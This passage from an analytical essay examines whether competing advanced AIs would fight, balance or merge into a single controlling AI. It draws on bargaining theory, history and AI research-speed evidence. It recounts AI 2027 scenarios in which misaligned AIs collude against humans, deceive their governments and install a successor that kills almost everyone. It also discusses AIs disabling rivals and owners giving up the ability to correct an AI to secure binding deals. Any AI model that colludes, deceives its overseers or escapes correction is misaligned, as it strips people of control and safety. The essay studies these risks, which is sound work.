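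The outcome also depends on how far ahead the players look. In Papazyan's model, if the players are patient enough, equality at full power is the only stable outcome, because catching up requires a temporary sacrifice and the benefits last forever. An AI with plans for the distant future might be that patient. Garfinkel and Skaperdas, however, review research in which patience leads to war, because a victory can improve the winner's position for good while a settlement has to be repeated. The results differ because nobody in Papazyan's model can win a lasting victory. If AIs could permanently disable each other, patience might give them more reason to attack.

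### A race between attack and defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who think several AIs would tend to be safer for people than one, examine the case of permanent defeat directly. In their model, the first power-seeking AI prepares an attack while the second, which appears later, prepares a defence. An attack permanently disables any target that has not finished defending itself. The first AI wins if

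attack time < lag time + defence time

where the lag is the delay between the two AIs' appearance. How long each AI takes to become capable of attack or defence doesn't matter, as long as both take equally long, because that period appears on both sides and cancels out.

A lag between the first AI and the second gives the leader an advantage even when defence is faster than attack. Suppose the first AI needs ten days to prepare an attack and the second needs four to prepare a defence. The defence succeeds if the second AI appears less than six days after the first, but a lag of a week lets the leader win.

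One of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples is someone who expects the lag to last months and both attack and defence to take days, with defence about twice as fast. They give this person a 91 percent probability that the lag is longer than the attack time, and a 1 percent probability that the lag is shorter but defence takes longer than attack. The leader wins in both cases, so its chance of winning is at least 92 percent. The remaining 8 percent is the probability that attack takes longest, in which case the result depends on the exact figures.

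Two further examples assume that the lag, attack time and defence time are each normally distributed. With an average lag of 60, attack time of 6 and defence time of 3, the leader is practically certain to win. If the lag is 15 and the attack time is 30, with the defence time unchanged, its chance falls to about 0.3 percent. These examples illustrate how the model works, and the leader's chance can be almost anything depending on the assumed lag and attack time.

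The leader may be favoured, though the case for this is provisional. In cyberwarfare, an attacker needs to find one flaw that the defender has missed. If each side has the resources to find only one flaw, they will probably find different ones and the attack will succeed. A defender with far more resources might find and fix nearly all its flaws, so the advantage could shift to defence as both sides invest more.

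The simplest version of the model assumes only two AIs, each of which knows whether it is first. The leader always attacks and the follower always defends. There is only one round, and timing determines the outcome with certainty. Neither side learns the other's choice before acting, and they cannot bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax the assumptions about the number of AIs, their knowledge of their position, their fixed roles and their automatic behaviour. An AI that might be second has more reason to defend, because it can usually survive a failed attack but not being caught without a defence. Additional rivals also make the leader's task harder, since it has to disable all of them and may have to divide its resources.

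The number of rivals may matter less than it seems, though. The nearest follower is normally the hardest to beat, because the others are further behind. If the leader can attack all its rivals at once, for example through a flaw they share, an attack fast enough to defeat the nearest follower will defeat the rest too. More AI projects would help preserve rivalry mainly by shortening the leader's lead over the nearest follower, or by using different designs that require separate attacks.

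Slowing all competitors down can also preserve rivalry. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the leader's attack takes 100 units of time and its rival's defence takes 50, but the rival is 51 units behind, so the leader wins by one unit. If scarce resources make both attack and defence take 50 percent longer, the times become 150 and 75. The lag stays at 51, so the defence is ready 24 units before the attack.

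The assumption of a single round is harder to accept. In the model, a successful defence lasts forever, but a real leader could try again with a new method, so rivalry would last only if every attempt failed.

### Empires and balances in history

States have had many chances to balance against each other, and the results vary by region. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History*, a 2007 paper by the political scientist William Wohlforth and colleagues, examined eight international systems outside modern Europe over more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency towards balance. In some of these systems, weaker states failed to stop one power from dominating the rest.

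Levine and Modica's *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State* (2013) measures the share of time that a single state controlled each of several regions. In China, one state dominated for about 72 percent of the 2,234 years after 221 BCE. The figure is 87 percent for Egypt between 2686 and 1069 BCE, and 84 percent for Persia between 550 BCE and 651 CE. In India and post-Roman continental Europe, two major exceptions, no state dominated for more than brief periods.

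Levine and Modica attribute these exceptions to strong outsiders behind natural barriers. England repeatedly intervened on the European continent to help the weaker side, and the sea made England hard to remove in return. Central Asian armies kept invading India across deserts and mountains. These outsiders could be small. England had about 8 percent of continental Europe's population, and Central Asia had about 5 percent of India's. Mongolia had less than half a percent of China's population, which may explain why China was united more often.

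The AI equivalent of England would be an AI that the others could not easily reach but that could still affect the contest among them. It might run on isolated computers with their own power supply, protected by a well-armed state. If every important AI depended on the same networks and chip factories, no such outsider would exist, and China might be a closer comparison than Europe. The analogy is limited, because geography would matter much less to software attacks than it did to cavalry.

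The figures also give some support to the view that rivalry would return. Dominant states collapsed, and China went through five periods of division after its first unification. But some of the usual causes of collapse, such as rebellious provinces or heirs who preferred luxury to war, might not affect an organisation of loyal copies. All of these states also had outsiders who could attack them or take over when they weakened, whereas a singleton covering the whole Earth would have no neighbours unless rivals had already settled in space.

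### Why coalitions fail

A balancing coalition protects all of its members, including any that contribute nothing. With the three AIs described earlier this hardly matters, because the coalition loses if either member leaves. Suppose instead that a leader with 40 percent faces ten rivals with 6 percent each. Seven of them would outweigh it, so each rival can hope to be one of the three that stay out and save their strength. If four stay out, the coalition is too weak. Additional rivals therefore give the leader more targets, but they also make a coalition harder to organise.

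AIs might reduce this problem by binding themselves to contribute, or by letting others inspect their software to confirm that they will. But an AI could make convincing false promises, and a rival may not know whether the program it inspected is the one that will run. The case for agreement depends largely on whether AIs could make trustworthy commitments. A coalition needs weaker commitments, since its members only have to cooperate until the threat has passed.

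A leader can also bribe potential members of a coalition to stay out. Before Qin united China in 221 BCE, its rivals tried several times to combine against it, and Qin used bribes and separate deals to keep them apart. The state of Qi stood aside while Qin conquered its neighbours, and was the last to fall. Qi's rulers might have foreseen this, as the AI with 25 percent did in the earlier example, but a threatened state may choose immediate safety even if it brings danger some years later. A patient AI that reasons well about the future might be harder to bribe than Qi was, but one that puts a high value on the next few months could be just as easy.

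The greatest problem may be rivals' delay in responding to a leader. A leader with 40 percent of all strength reaches half once it has grown by a factor of 1.5 relative to everyone else. If it grows ten percentage points a year faster than they do, this takes about four years, which is enough time for considerable diplomacy. If it doubles in strength every month and its rivals double every two months, it takes about five weeks. Whether AI research could advance that fast is a separate question, but such growth would leave rivals little time to agree on a response.

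Rivals would also have to notice in time that one AI was pulling ahead. A state can count another state's ships and divisions, but an unreleased AI's abilities are much harder to observe. AIs could probably monitor each other more closely than human governments do and exchange plans faster, although a leader might use the same abilities to hide what it was doing. If members of a coalition disagreed about the leader's strength, some would think it too early to act and others would think it too late.

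Rivals could get round this by acting before anyone knows who will win. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines a forecast by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that great powers would use cyberattacks, or even physical strikes, on a rival's data centres to stop it from building superintelligence first. Such sabotage would not require a formal alliance, so free riding and bribery would be less of an obstacle. But it works only against projects that others can find and reach, and a failed strike could start the conflict it was meant to prevent.

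### Measuring whether a balance would hold

Researchers could estimate the decisiveness parameter for at least some kinds of conflict. The ratio formula implies that

log of the odds of winning = m · log(x₁/x₂)

so they could run many simulated cyberattacks, give the two sides different amounts of computing power, and see how the odds change. If doubling one side's computing power changes even odds to 2 to 1, m equals 1. Odds of 4 to 1 would mean that m is 2, and odds of about 1.4 to 1 would mean that it is 0.5. The experiments would have to cover more than one type of attack, and they would not reveal how a physical war over factories or power plants would go.

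The same exercises could record how long attackers need to exploit a new flaw and how long defenders need to repair it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's inequality uses these two times and the time that rival projects take to match the leader's best AI. It would also help to know whether a winner could use captured computers immediately. If defenders could make their hardware useless on capture, the leader would face the second rival with only the strength it started with. At m = 2, this reduces its chance of beating the two weaker AIs in turn from 51 percent to 41 percent.

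Coalitions are easier to study. Experimenters could give three AI agents 40, 35 and 25 percent of the resources in a game, let them negotiate privately, and count how often the weaker two stay together when the leader can bribe one of them. They could then hide the leader's true strength, or shorten the time for negotiation, to see which change breaks up more coalitions. Repeating the game with newer models would show whether more capable AIs unite against the leader more reliably or are just better at persuading each other to defect.

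## The case that rivals unite by agreement

Rivals that wanted permanent peace would need an agreement that still bound them after the danger had passed, which a balancing coalition doesn't have to do. *Superintelligence* calls this route to a singleton "unification by treaty". By collaborating, rivals could avoid wars and arms races, and settle space without racing each other for it. In 2005 Bostrom noted that arms races are expensive even when they don't lead to war, and cited a model of Hanson's in which competing space colonists burn up the resources they all want. An AI with limited needs would have another reason to sign, because a guaranteed share of the future would satisfy it, while losing a war would leave it with nothing.

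### Trading or merging

Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each hides what it knows. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the combined company has to manage more people whose aims differ from its own.

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, pointed out that AIs could merge without that drawback by building a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals, and then giving it all their information and property. Each would have to check the new AI only once, during its construction. Dai thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running, and concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai argued that this ability would let AIs cooperate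 more easily, and in larger numbers, than people can.

### What the bargain would look like

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight. War destroys things, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand to terms that reflect the likely result.

In a simple example, two AIs hold 60 and 40 percent of all power, and each one's chance of winning a war equals its share. The war destroys 30 percent of all resources, and the winner takes the rest. On average, fighting gives the stronger AI 0.6 × 70 = 42 percent of the original resources and the weaker one 0.4 × 70 = 28 percent. Both do better by agreeing to split the resources so that the stronger AI gets between 42 and 72 percent.

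If p is an AI's chance of winning and d is the fraction that war destroys, fighting is worth p(1 − d) to it. When the two divide the savings from peace equally, its share is

p(1 − d) + d/2

| Stronger AI's chance of winning | War destroys | Shares for it that both prefer to war | Its share if they divide the savings equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 42–72% | 57% |
| 60% | 10% | 54–64% | 59% |
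| 80% | 30% | 56–86% | 71% |
| 95% | 30% | 66.5–96.5% | 81.5% |

The AIs' relative strength therefore sets the range of possible agreements, and a more destructive war widens it. The model doesn't require the AIs to split the savings from avoiding war equally. An AI that could make one final offer and refuse to negotiate would claim nearly all of the savings, so the stronger AI in the first row could get anywhere from 42 to 72 percent, depending on who makes the offer.

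If the AIs merge, they also have to choose how much weight their successor gives each AI's goal, and the weights that produce the agreed split can differ from the shares themselves. If both AIs value resources strictly in proportion to quantity and want different things, a successor that gives the stronger one's goal a weight of 0.57 will devote all resources to that goal, because every unit counts for more there. The partners would have to write the shares directly into the successor's instructions.

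A weighted average works better when each extra unit matters less than the one before. If an AI's satisfaction is the square root of its share, a 60:40 split requires weights of about 0.55 and 0.45, and an 80:20 split requires two thirds and one third. Such AIs also dislike gambling. In the first example, both would prefer peace to war at any split that gave the stronger one between 25 and 89 percent.

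### Why they might fight anyway

Fearon's first explanation for war is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't. Suppose the weaker AI makes the offer and can't tell whether its rival has a 60 or an 80 percent chance of winning. If it offers 56 percent of what is at stake, either kind of rival will accept, and it keeps 44. If it offers 42 percent, a 60 percent rival will accept and leave it with 58, but an 80 percent rival will fight and leave it with 14 on average. An AI that is 75 percent sure it faces the 60 percent rival expects 47 from the low offer, which is more than 44, so it will make that offer and accept a one in four chance of war.

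A rival can't prove that it is strong by saying so, because it would say the same if it were weak. It could open its systems to inspection, but the inspector might find flaws to attack.

Better information doesn't always lead to peace either. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, observes that in 1939 Britain became more willing to fight as it grew surer of Hitler's aims, because it concluded that satisfying him would require concessions it could not accept.

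Powell puts more emphasis on promises that a rival will later have reason to break. Suppose the stronger AI expects its chance of winning to fall from 60 to 10 percent before the next round of negotiation. By fighting now, it can secure 42 percent of everything on average. If it waits, its rival will be able to get 63 percent by fighting, so the rival can't credibly promise to leave it more than 37 percent. The stronger AI attacks, even though both would have preferred a lasting 50:50 split. When the players are patient, a deal fails if

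Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the expected shift in the chance of winning. A war that destroys 30 percent of resources makes deals robust against shifts of up to about 43 percentage points. If war destroys only 10 percent, a shift of just over 11 points is enough to prevent a deal. A software attack that left the loser's chips and factories intact might destroy very little, so AIs that could conquer each other cleanly would find peace harder to keep.

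The shift has to happen faster than the AIs can renegotiate. They could manage a gradual decline through small concessions, and might adjust the terms every hour if necessary. A sudden research breakthrough would give them no time to renegotiate.

Even a stable truce can use up more resources than a war. Powell notes that states may prefer war to maintaining deterrence forever. If two AIs had to devote 35 percent of all resources to guarding against each other, a war that destroyed 30 percent and left one winner would waste less. A merger would remove the need for this guarding and leave no separate rivals whose relative strength could shift.

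Some stakes seem impossible to divide, such as control of the only factory that makes advanced chips. Fearon doubted that this explains many wars, because one state can usually compensate the other with something else. Powell adds that states could draw lots. If the stronger AI had a 60 percent chance of winning a war over the factory, a lottery could give it the same chance without the damage. But the loser could still start a war after the draw.

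If three AIs hold 40, 35 and 25 percent of the total strength, any two can overpower the third. Suppose the two strongest agree to share everything 55:45. The smallest can offer the middle one 60 percent and keep 40 for itself, which is better for both. The strongest would then get nothing, but it can respond by offering the smallest more than 40 percent. No split is safe from a counteroffer, so each pair has a reason to make its agreement irreversible before the third can respond.

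### The deal in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes such a merger in detail. In one of its two endings, the leading American and Chinese AIs are both misaligned, and they secretly agree to support each other against humans. Each tells its own government that the other country is building terrifying weapons. After a huge arms build-up, the AIs propose that both countries replace them with a jointly designed successor called Consensus-1. The governments believe it will serve both nations, but it pursues a compromise between the two AIs' own goals, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

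Neither AI has to trust the other, because the replacement happens in stages. If one side breaks the deal when the replacement is 30 percent complete, it has to fight the 30 percent of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI, as well as everything on the other side. Of the AIs with 60 and 40 percent, the stronger would then have 42 percent against 58. It would lose its majority once it had replaced a sixth of its systems. But a leader with 90 percent could break the deal with the odds in its favour until 44 percent of its systems had been replaced. Staged replacement therefore protects closely matched rivals much better than very unequal ones.

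In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the American AI is aligned with its makers and the Chinese one isn't. The Chinese AI offers to betray its government. The two sides divide the rights to resources in space according to their power, so the American AI gets most of them. The Chinese AI will also let the Americans overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few percent more of those resources. A public peace treaty hides these terms from China. Both countries install chips that can run only Consensus-1, which must enforce the agreement despite any later orders or retraining.

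The group's 2026 follow-up, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, has three AIs and a less favourable result for people. Two misaligned AIs obtain 75 percent of space, although they estimate their chance of taking over at only 10 percent. In the scenario, the third AI, which is aligned with the United States, accepts this because it wants to avoid both deaths and the risk of losing everything. By the formula above, if the American side had the remaining 90 percent chance of winning and all three AIs valued resources in proportion to quantity, war would have to destroy at least 72 percent of the total to justify such a large concession. Caring about people can therefore weaken an AI's negotiating position, since a rival can threaten to harm them.

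The follow-up also shows how difficult the transition might be. Manufacturing enough of the special chips takes almost a year. For the first few months, governments keep about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power shut down and search for hidden data centres. In the scenario, the deal could collapse at any time, and the author followed the branch where it holds partly because that was easier to model. The author first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which Consensus-1 upheld the interests of many nations. Both ran into problems, and the author wasn't sure whether this reflected reality or a lack of imagination.

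### Whether they could trust the successor

These stories assume that the AIs know how to give a new AI exactly the goals they agree on. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, a short post from 2023, expresses doubt that AIs will have goals in a form they can add together. It compares AIs reading each other's code to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans.

Gatlen's *AI 2027 Response* raises similar doubts about the scenario's deal. An AI's values are spread throughout its network, and Gatlen gives a 90 percent probability that extracting and transplanting them accurately would take the American AI more than a year. The weaker AI would also struggle to tell whether a much more capable partner had hidden something in the design. That weakens Dai's argument that a new AI is easier to check than an old one, because the weaker partner still has to understand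 the design even though a jointly built AI has no secret history.

Gatlen suggests a lottery as a simpler alternative. Suppose a war between an American AI and a Chinese AI had a 50 percent chance of destroying both, a 40 percent chance of ending in an American win, and a 10 percent chance of ending in a Chinese win. A lottery that deleted the loser, with the American AI winning 80 percent of the time and the Chinese AI 20 percent, would double each one's chance of survival. But someone would have to make the loser accept deletion, and Gatlen doubts that the AIs could arrange this without a stronger third party.

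Rivals that can't yet build a trustworthy successor could cooperate in cruder ways. In the 2026 scenario, the two misaligned AIs first mix hundreds of thousands of their copies throughout one company so that neither can seize power alone, but this arrangement lasts only while they need each other.

Experiments with current models from different developers could test some of these claims. If the software running a game automatically carries out whatever deal the models reach, the experiment tests how well they bargain but leaves out the problem of enforcement. A more informative experiment would have the models hand over resources in stages, with a chance to cheat after each one, and would vary how unequal they are at the start. It would still not show whether an AI can verify another's goals.

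### Whether a compact counts as one AI in control

In one ending of *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 replaces both misaligned AIs and inherits their goals, so a single AI controls the world. In the other ending, and in the 2026 scenario, it acts more like a court and police force for parties that keep their own goals and territories.

Both arrangements are singletons by Bostrom's definition, as long as no member can break away. Bostrom imagined a superintelligent singleton that its inhabitants would hardly notice, because it did little more than guarantee security. If most of the world's chips will run only an AI that upholds the treaty, no member can abandon it, and one agency has final authority even though several sets of goals survive.

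### What people could expect

AIs that agree with each other may have no reason to include anyone else. Hanson hoped that people could live comfortably off their property after AIs surpassed them, as long as the AIs kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human owners. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* replies that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace, so preserving today's legal institutions would probably not protect people. If merging is too difficult, AIs might depend on contracts and courts for much longer, and Hanson's hope would be more reasonable.

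People would have some leverage while they could still do damage. If they had no chance of defeating the AIs but could destroy 5 percent of all resources in a losing war, then under the bargaining model they could demand up to 5 percent in exchange for peace. But Powell's argument applies to this kind of promise, because the AIs would have no reason to keep it once people had lost the ability to fight. People would need their share written into the successor's goals before then, and a way to check that it was there. In the 2026 scenario, political leaders accept Consensus-1 because they can't tell what it will really do.

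People would do better if one of the negotiating AIs represented them. In both stories with an aligned American AI, people keep the Earth and part of space, though China's government loses everything. But as Dai's 2019 post points out, an AI that lets people shut it down or change its goals may be unable to merge with one that doesn't, because its partner can't rely on a promise that people can cancel. To make a binding deal, its owners might have to give up the power to correct it, and they could not get that power back if they later found a mistake.

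A failure to agree could be just as bad for people. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* treats failed bargaining between AIs as an existential risk in its own right, since the worst conflicts could cause human extinction. People therefore have an interest in AIs being able to make peace, but only on terms people can inspect while they still have the power to reject them.

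## Whether a lead in AI research grows or shrinks

How wars, coalitions and bargains among AIs turn out depends on how far ahead the strongest is. That distance could change quickly once AIs do most AI research, because whoever has the best AI would also have the best researchers. Whether the lead would then grow depends on how much progress each round of research yields and how many of the leader's discoveries reach its rivals.

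### The loop and its returns

Recursive self-improvement starts when AIs do the research that produces better AIs. Suppose a company's AIs find a way to run the same model with half the computing power. The company can then run twice as many copies on the chips it already owns, put them all to work on research, and find the next improvement sooner. It doesn't have to build a factory between improvements, so AI could improve much faster than an ordinary industry grows.

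The easy improvements tend to come first, though, so later ones take more work. Whether progress still speeds up depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency (how much AI work a given stock of chips can do) doubles each time the total research effort spent so far doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency adds research effort faster than the work gets harder, so the next doubling takes less time. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last unless someone adds chips or staff.

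When AIs do all the research on a fixed number of chips, r corresponds to an exponent of

p = 2 − 1/r

in the growth test. Returns above 1 therefore mean superexponential growth. The table follows two identical rivals that share nothing. The follower is six months behind, and the first doubling takes six months, so the leader starts out twice as efficient.

| Returns (r) | Time for the leader's efficiency to rise about 1,000-fold | Leader's efficiency by then, as a multiple of the follower's |
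|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12.3 years | 1.15 |
| 1 | 5 years | 2 |
| 1.2 | 3.1 years | 6 |
| 2 | 1.7 years | 108 |

The follower stays exactly six months behind in every row. When r is 0.8, it still nearly catches up, because six months of progress amounts to less and less.

In principle, anyone could work out r from past trends by dividing the doubling time of research effort by the doubling time of efficiency. If effort doubled every twelve months and efficiency doubled every eight, r would be 1.5. In this example, improvements get harder to find, because effort has to grow exponentially to keep up a steady percentage rate of progress, yet r is well above 1. The field's need for exponentially more researchers and chips is therefore not enough to show that returns are low, though people sometimes argue that it is.

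Neither is easy to measure. In 2025 Forethought put r at about 1.2 but considered anything from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible. At 0.4, each doubling would take almost three times as long as the last, while at 3.6 it would take about 40 percent less time. The best estimate is slightly above the point where a leader starts to pull away, but the plausible range includes both outcomes.

### Chips and training time as brakes

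AI researchers have to test their ideas, and experiments use chips that better software can't create. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple formula in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

speed of research = √(labour × experiment compute)

Ten times as much labour on the same chips then makes research only 3.2 times faster, so a runaway loop requires a higher r. If r was estimated from years when staff and chips grew together, and only AI labour grows from now on, r has to exceed 2 for each doubling to take less time than the one before. A developer could ease this limit by buying more chips, but factories and power plants take months or years to build.

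Training time also limits how fast a lead can grow. If it takes three to six months to train a successor, a leader with a six-month lead gets through only one or two rounds before its rival reaches the leader's starting point. For a lead to become overwhelming, capability has to double in much less time than the gap between the rivals. A loop that doubles capability once a year might transform the world, but a follower three months behind would still have about 84 percent of the leader's capability.

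Some improvements don't require a new model. A developer can rewrite the tools and instructions around an existing AI within hours, and a future AI might learn new skills on the job, as people do. It is unclear how much such changes could improve an AI without retraining.

AIs also still struggle with part of the discovery process. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which AI agents had to find a new training technique by themselves. The agents tried to match the improvement that human researchers had recently achieved with a method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. They had never seen the paper on that method. Despite running experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing, they achieved at most 15 percent of the human method's gains. The test had only one target, so it is weak evidence about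 the average discovery, but it suggests that in October 2026 AI research still needed people for some of its most valuable steps.

### Kokotajlo's argument that a short lead is enough

A common view in 2019 was that gradual progress in AI ruled out a single winner, because no project could produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted that AI might resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, but still saw at least a 30 percent chance that one project or AI would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

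Kokotajlo used military history to estimate how long a lead would have to be to prove decisive. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent has roughly a 90 percent chance of winning. Kokotajlo imagined giving countries similar ratings, and guessed that Germany in 1939 would have stood about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within ten years. Kokotajlo thought that several times in the past 300 years, the leading power could probably have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. If so, a 30-year lead would have been decisive. When progress is 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is 0.3 to 3 years, and technology companies often have leads of that length.

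Kokotajlo then used a toy model to explain how a project could build up such a lead even if the rest of the world made far more discoveries in total. In the model, each project makes discoveries at its own rate and either publishes or hoards them. It can use everything public plus its own hoard. Since all projects have the same public discoveries, the one with the largest hoard has the most to work with. If having more ideas makes research faster, its hoard will also grow fastest.

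Leaks and spying could shrink a lead. Kokotajlo expected them to increase only a little, because people would still work in the same kinds of companies and governments while research went 10 to 100 times faster. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but it had to guard a whole economy for decades, whereas an AI company might have to guard its methods for a few years. An AI project also might not need to sell its discoveries to fund itself. DeepMind, Google's AI company, was losing about a billion dollars a year at the time, and its parent company kept funding it.

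### The mistake

Kokotajlo later found a flaw in this reasoning and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where DSA stands for "decisive strategic advantage". The toy model shows a growing lead in hoarded ideas, but the historical argument depends on a lead measured in years. Kokotajlo had treated the two as the same thing, and didn't think any critics who commented on the original essay had noticed.

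If two AI projects improve at an accelerating rate along the same path and share nothing, the leader gets further ahead in ideas while its lead in time stays fixed. The same happens when two identical cars speed up on the way to a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first.

Public discoveries act like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If most of each car's acceleration comes from the wind, the second soon passes any given point much less than three seconds after the first. Kokotajlo supposed that the leading project finds 10 percent of its new ideas itself and takes the other 90 percent from public research. Its lead in ideas would still grow slightly, but its lead in time would shrink dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead throughout a period when progress is ten times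 faster would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century.

### Clock-time leads and capability leads

A clock-time lead is how long a follower needs to reach the point where the leader stands now. A capability lead is how much more the leader can do at a given moment. When capability doubles at regular intervals, the two are related by

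capability lead = 2^(clock-time lead ÷ doubling time)

If a rival stays six months behind, the leader is twice as capable as the rival when capability doubles every six months, and 64 times as capable when it doubles every month.

| Follower's lag | Capability doubles every 6 months | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 2 months | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2 |

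Faster progress therefore widens the capability lead only if the lag doesn't shrink in proportion. If progress becomes six times faster and the lag falls from six months to one, the leader is still 2 times ahead.

Both kinds of lead matter in a conflict. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's race between attack and defence depends partly on clock time, because an attack has to succeed before the follower finishes its defences. The odds in an open fight depend on capability. Kokotajlo originally measured the lead in clock time but assumed that victory would take less time as progress sped up. When a reader suggested that the lead in ideas might be what counts, he agreed that a better model might work that way.

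### How shared discoveries shrink the lag

Suppose two projects each gain 100 ideas a year, and the leader is 50 ideas, or six months, ahead. Then research speeds up tenfold, mostly outside these two projects, and both can use 900 new public ideas a year. The leader also finds 100 a year in private, and the follower finds 80. After a year, the lead has grown to 70 ideas, but the follower now gains 980 ideas a year, so it is only 26 days behind. The leader would need to be 490 ideas ahead to have a six-month lead again.

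If every 100 ideas doubled capability, the leader would have gone from 1.4 times as capable as the follower to 1.6 times. It would be slightly stronger in a fight, but it would have less than a month to use that advantage before the follower reached the leader's current level. An AI that needed two months to prepare an attack could no longer expect to finish before its rival reached that level.

The result changes if the leader does a large part of the world's research. Kokotajlo still thought that a decisive strategic advantage was probably within reach of a company that did 30 percent of all strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. The earlier formula, which assumes that rivals share everything with each other, gives a rough check. If the leader makes 30 percent of all improvements and keeps every one secret, its rivals move at 70 percent of its pace.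 If they started level with it, they would be about ten months behind after two years, which is within Kokotajlo's range of 0.3 to 3 years. If the leader made only 5 percent of improvements, they would be about five and a half weeks behind, well short of that range.

Secrets could also last longer relative to the pace of research. If AIs make discoveries ten times faster but leaks happen at the same rate, leaked discoveries will be further behind the leader's latest work. Kokotajlo accepted this as a reason to think a decisive lead is more likely with AI than in the past, but wasn't sure it outweighs the effect of shared progress. But a rival that steals a finished model could close the whole gap at once, however many discoveries the leader had kept secret.

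### Research speed at Anthropic

All this matters only if AI speeds up AI research. The most detailed evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent a small team to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for eleven weeks. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and staff. It concluded that on tasks with clear goals, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

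*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and at 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other labs. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than those of other developers.

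METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project used this figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) to estimate that AI alone was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. By their estimate, this put reality five months ahead of the group's *AI 2027* scenario. Unless developers deliberately slow down, the group now expects that by the end of 2027 there will be an AI so good at research that a company would rather keep it than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

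The finding surprised the group. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of its forecasting model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent. Only a year before the finding, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) had pushed back the group's forecast for the full automation of coding by three to five years, largely because the group expected less help from AI before that point. Forecasts that move this far in both directions within a year deserve wide margins of error.

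Cotra worked backwards from METR's figure to estimate how much faster the researchers must be working. Capability grows through better software and larger training runs. If AI speeds up only the software, software progress has to more than double for total progress to double. It would have to be 3 times as fast if software had supplied half of earlier progress, and 2.5 times if it had supplied two thirds. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra used 2 to 3. By the square-root formula, that speedup takes 4 to 9 times as much research labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra's final guess was about 10 times as much. Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar figure, about 12.

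### Why the speed-up is hard to measure

Self-reports and output counts can both mislead. METR (2026) reported in February that more and more developers were refusing to work without AI in its trial, which compared developers working with and without it. Those who refused were probably the people AI helped most, so the trial was likely to understate the effect. In August the AI Futures Project had to reconcile the trial's estimates that AI multiplied productivity by 1.04 to 1.2 with an Anthropic staff survey in which the average estimate was 4. Its leading forecaster settled on a multiplier of about 2 for coding.

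Anthropic's researchers were also producing eight times as much code as before. METR (2026) showed in July that at least two different situations could produce this number. AI might have made coding more than 20 times faster, but extra code had little value because other tasks, such as deciding what to test, became the bottleneck. Or AI might have sped up coding only modestly, and researchers wrote much more code because it was very useful.

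METR's later estimate avoids part of this problem because it measures how good the models are instead of how busy the researchers are. But it has to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed at the company. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. The public can't check the 80 percent because Anthropic redacted the evidence behind it.

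### Google's conflicting signals

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on one of its models, states that there was no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a significant factor in the lab's recent progress and faster releases (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*).

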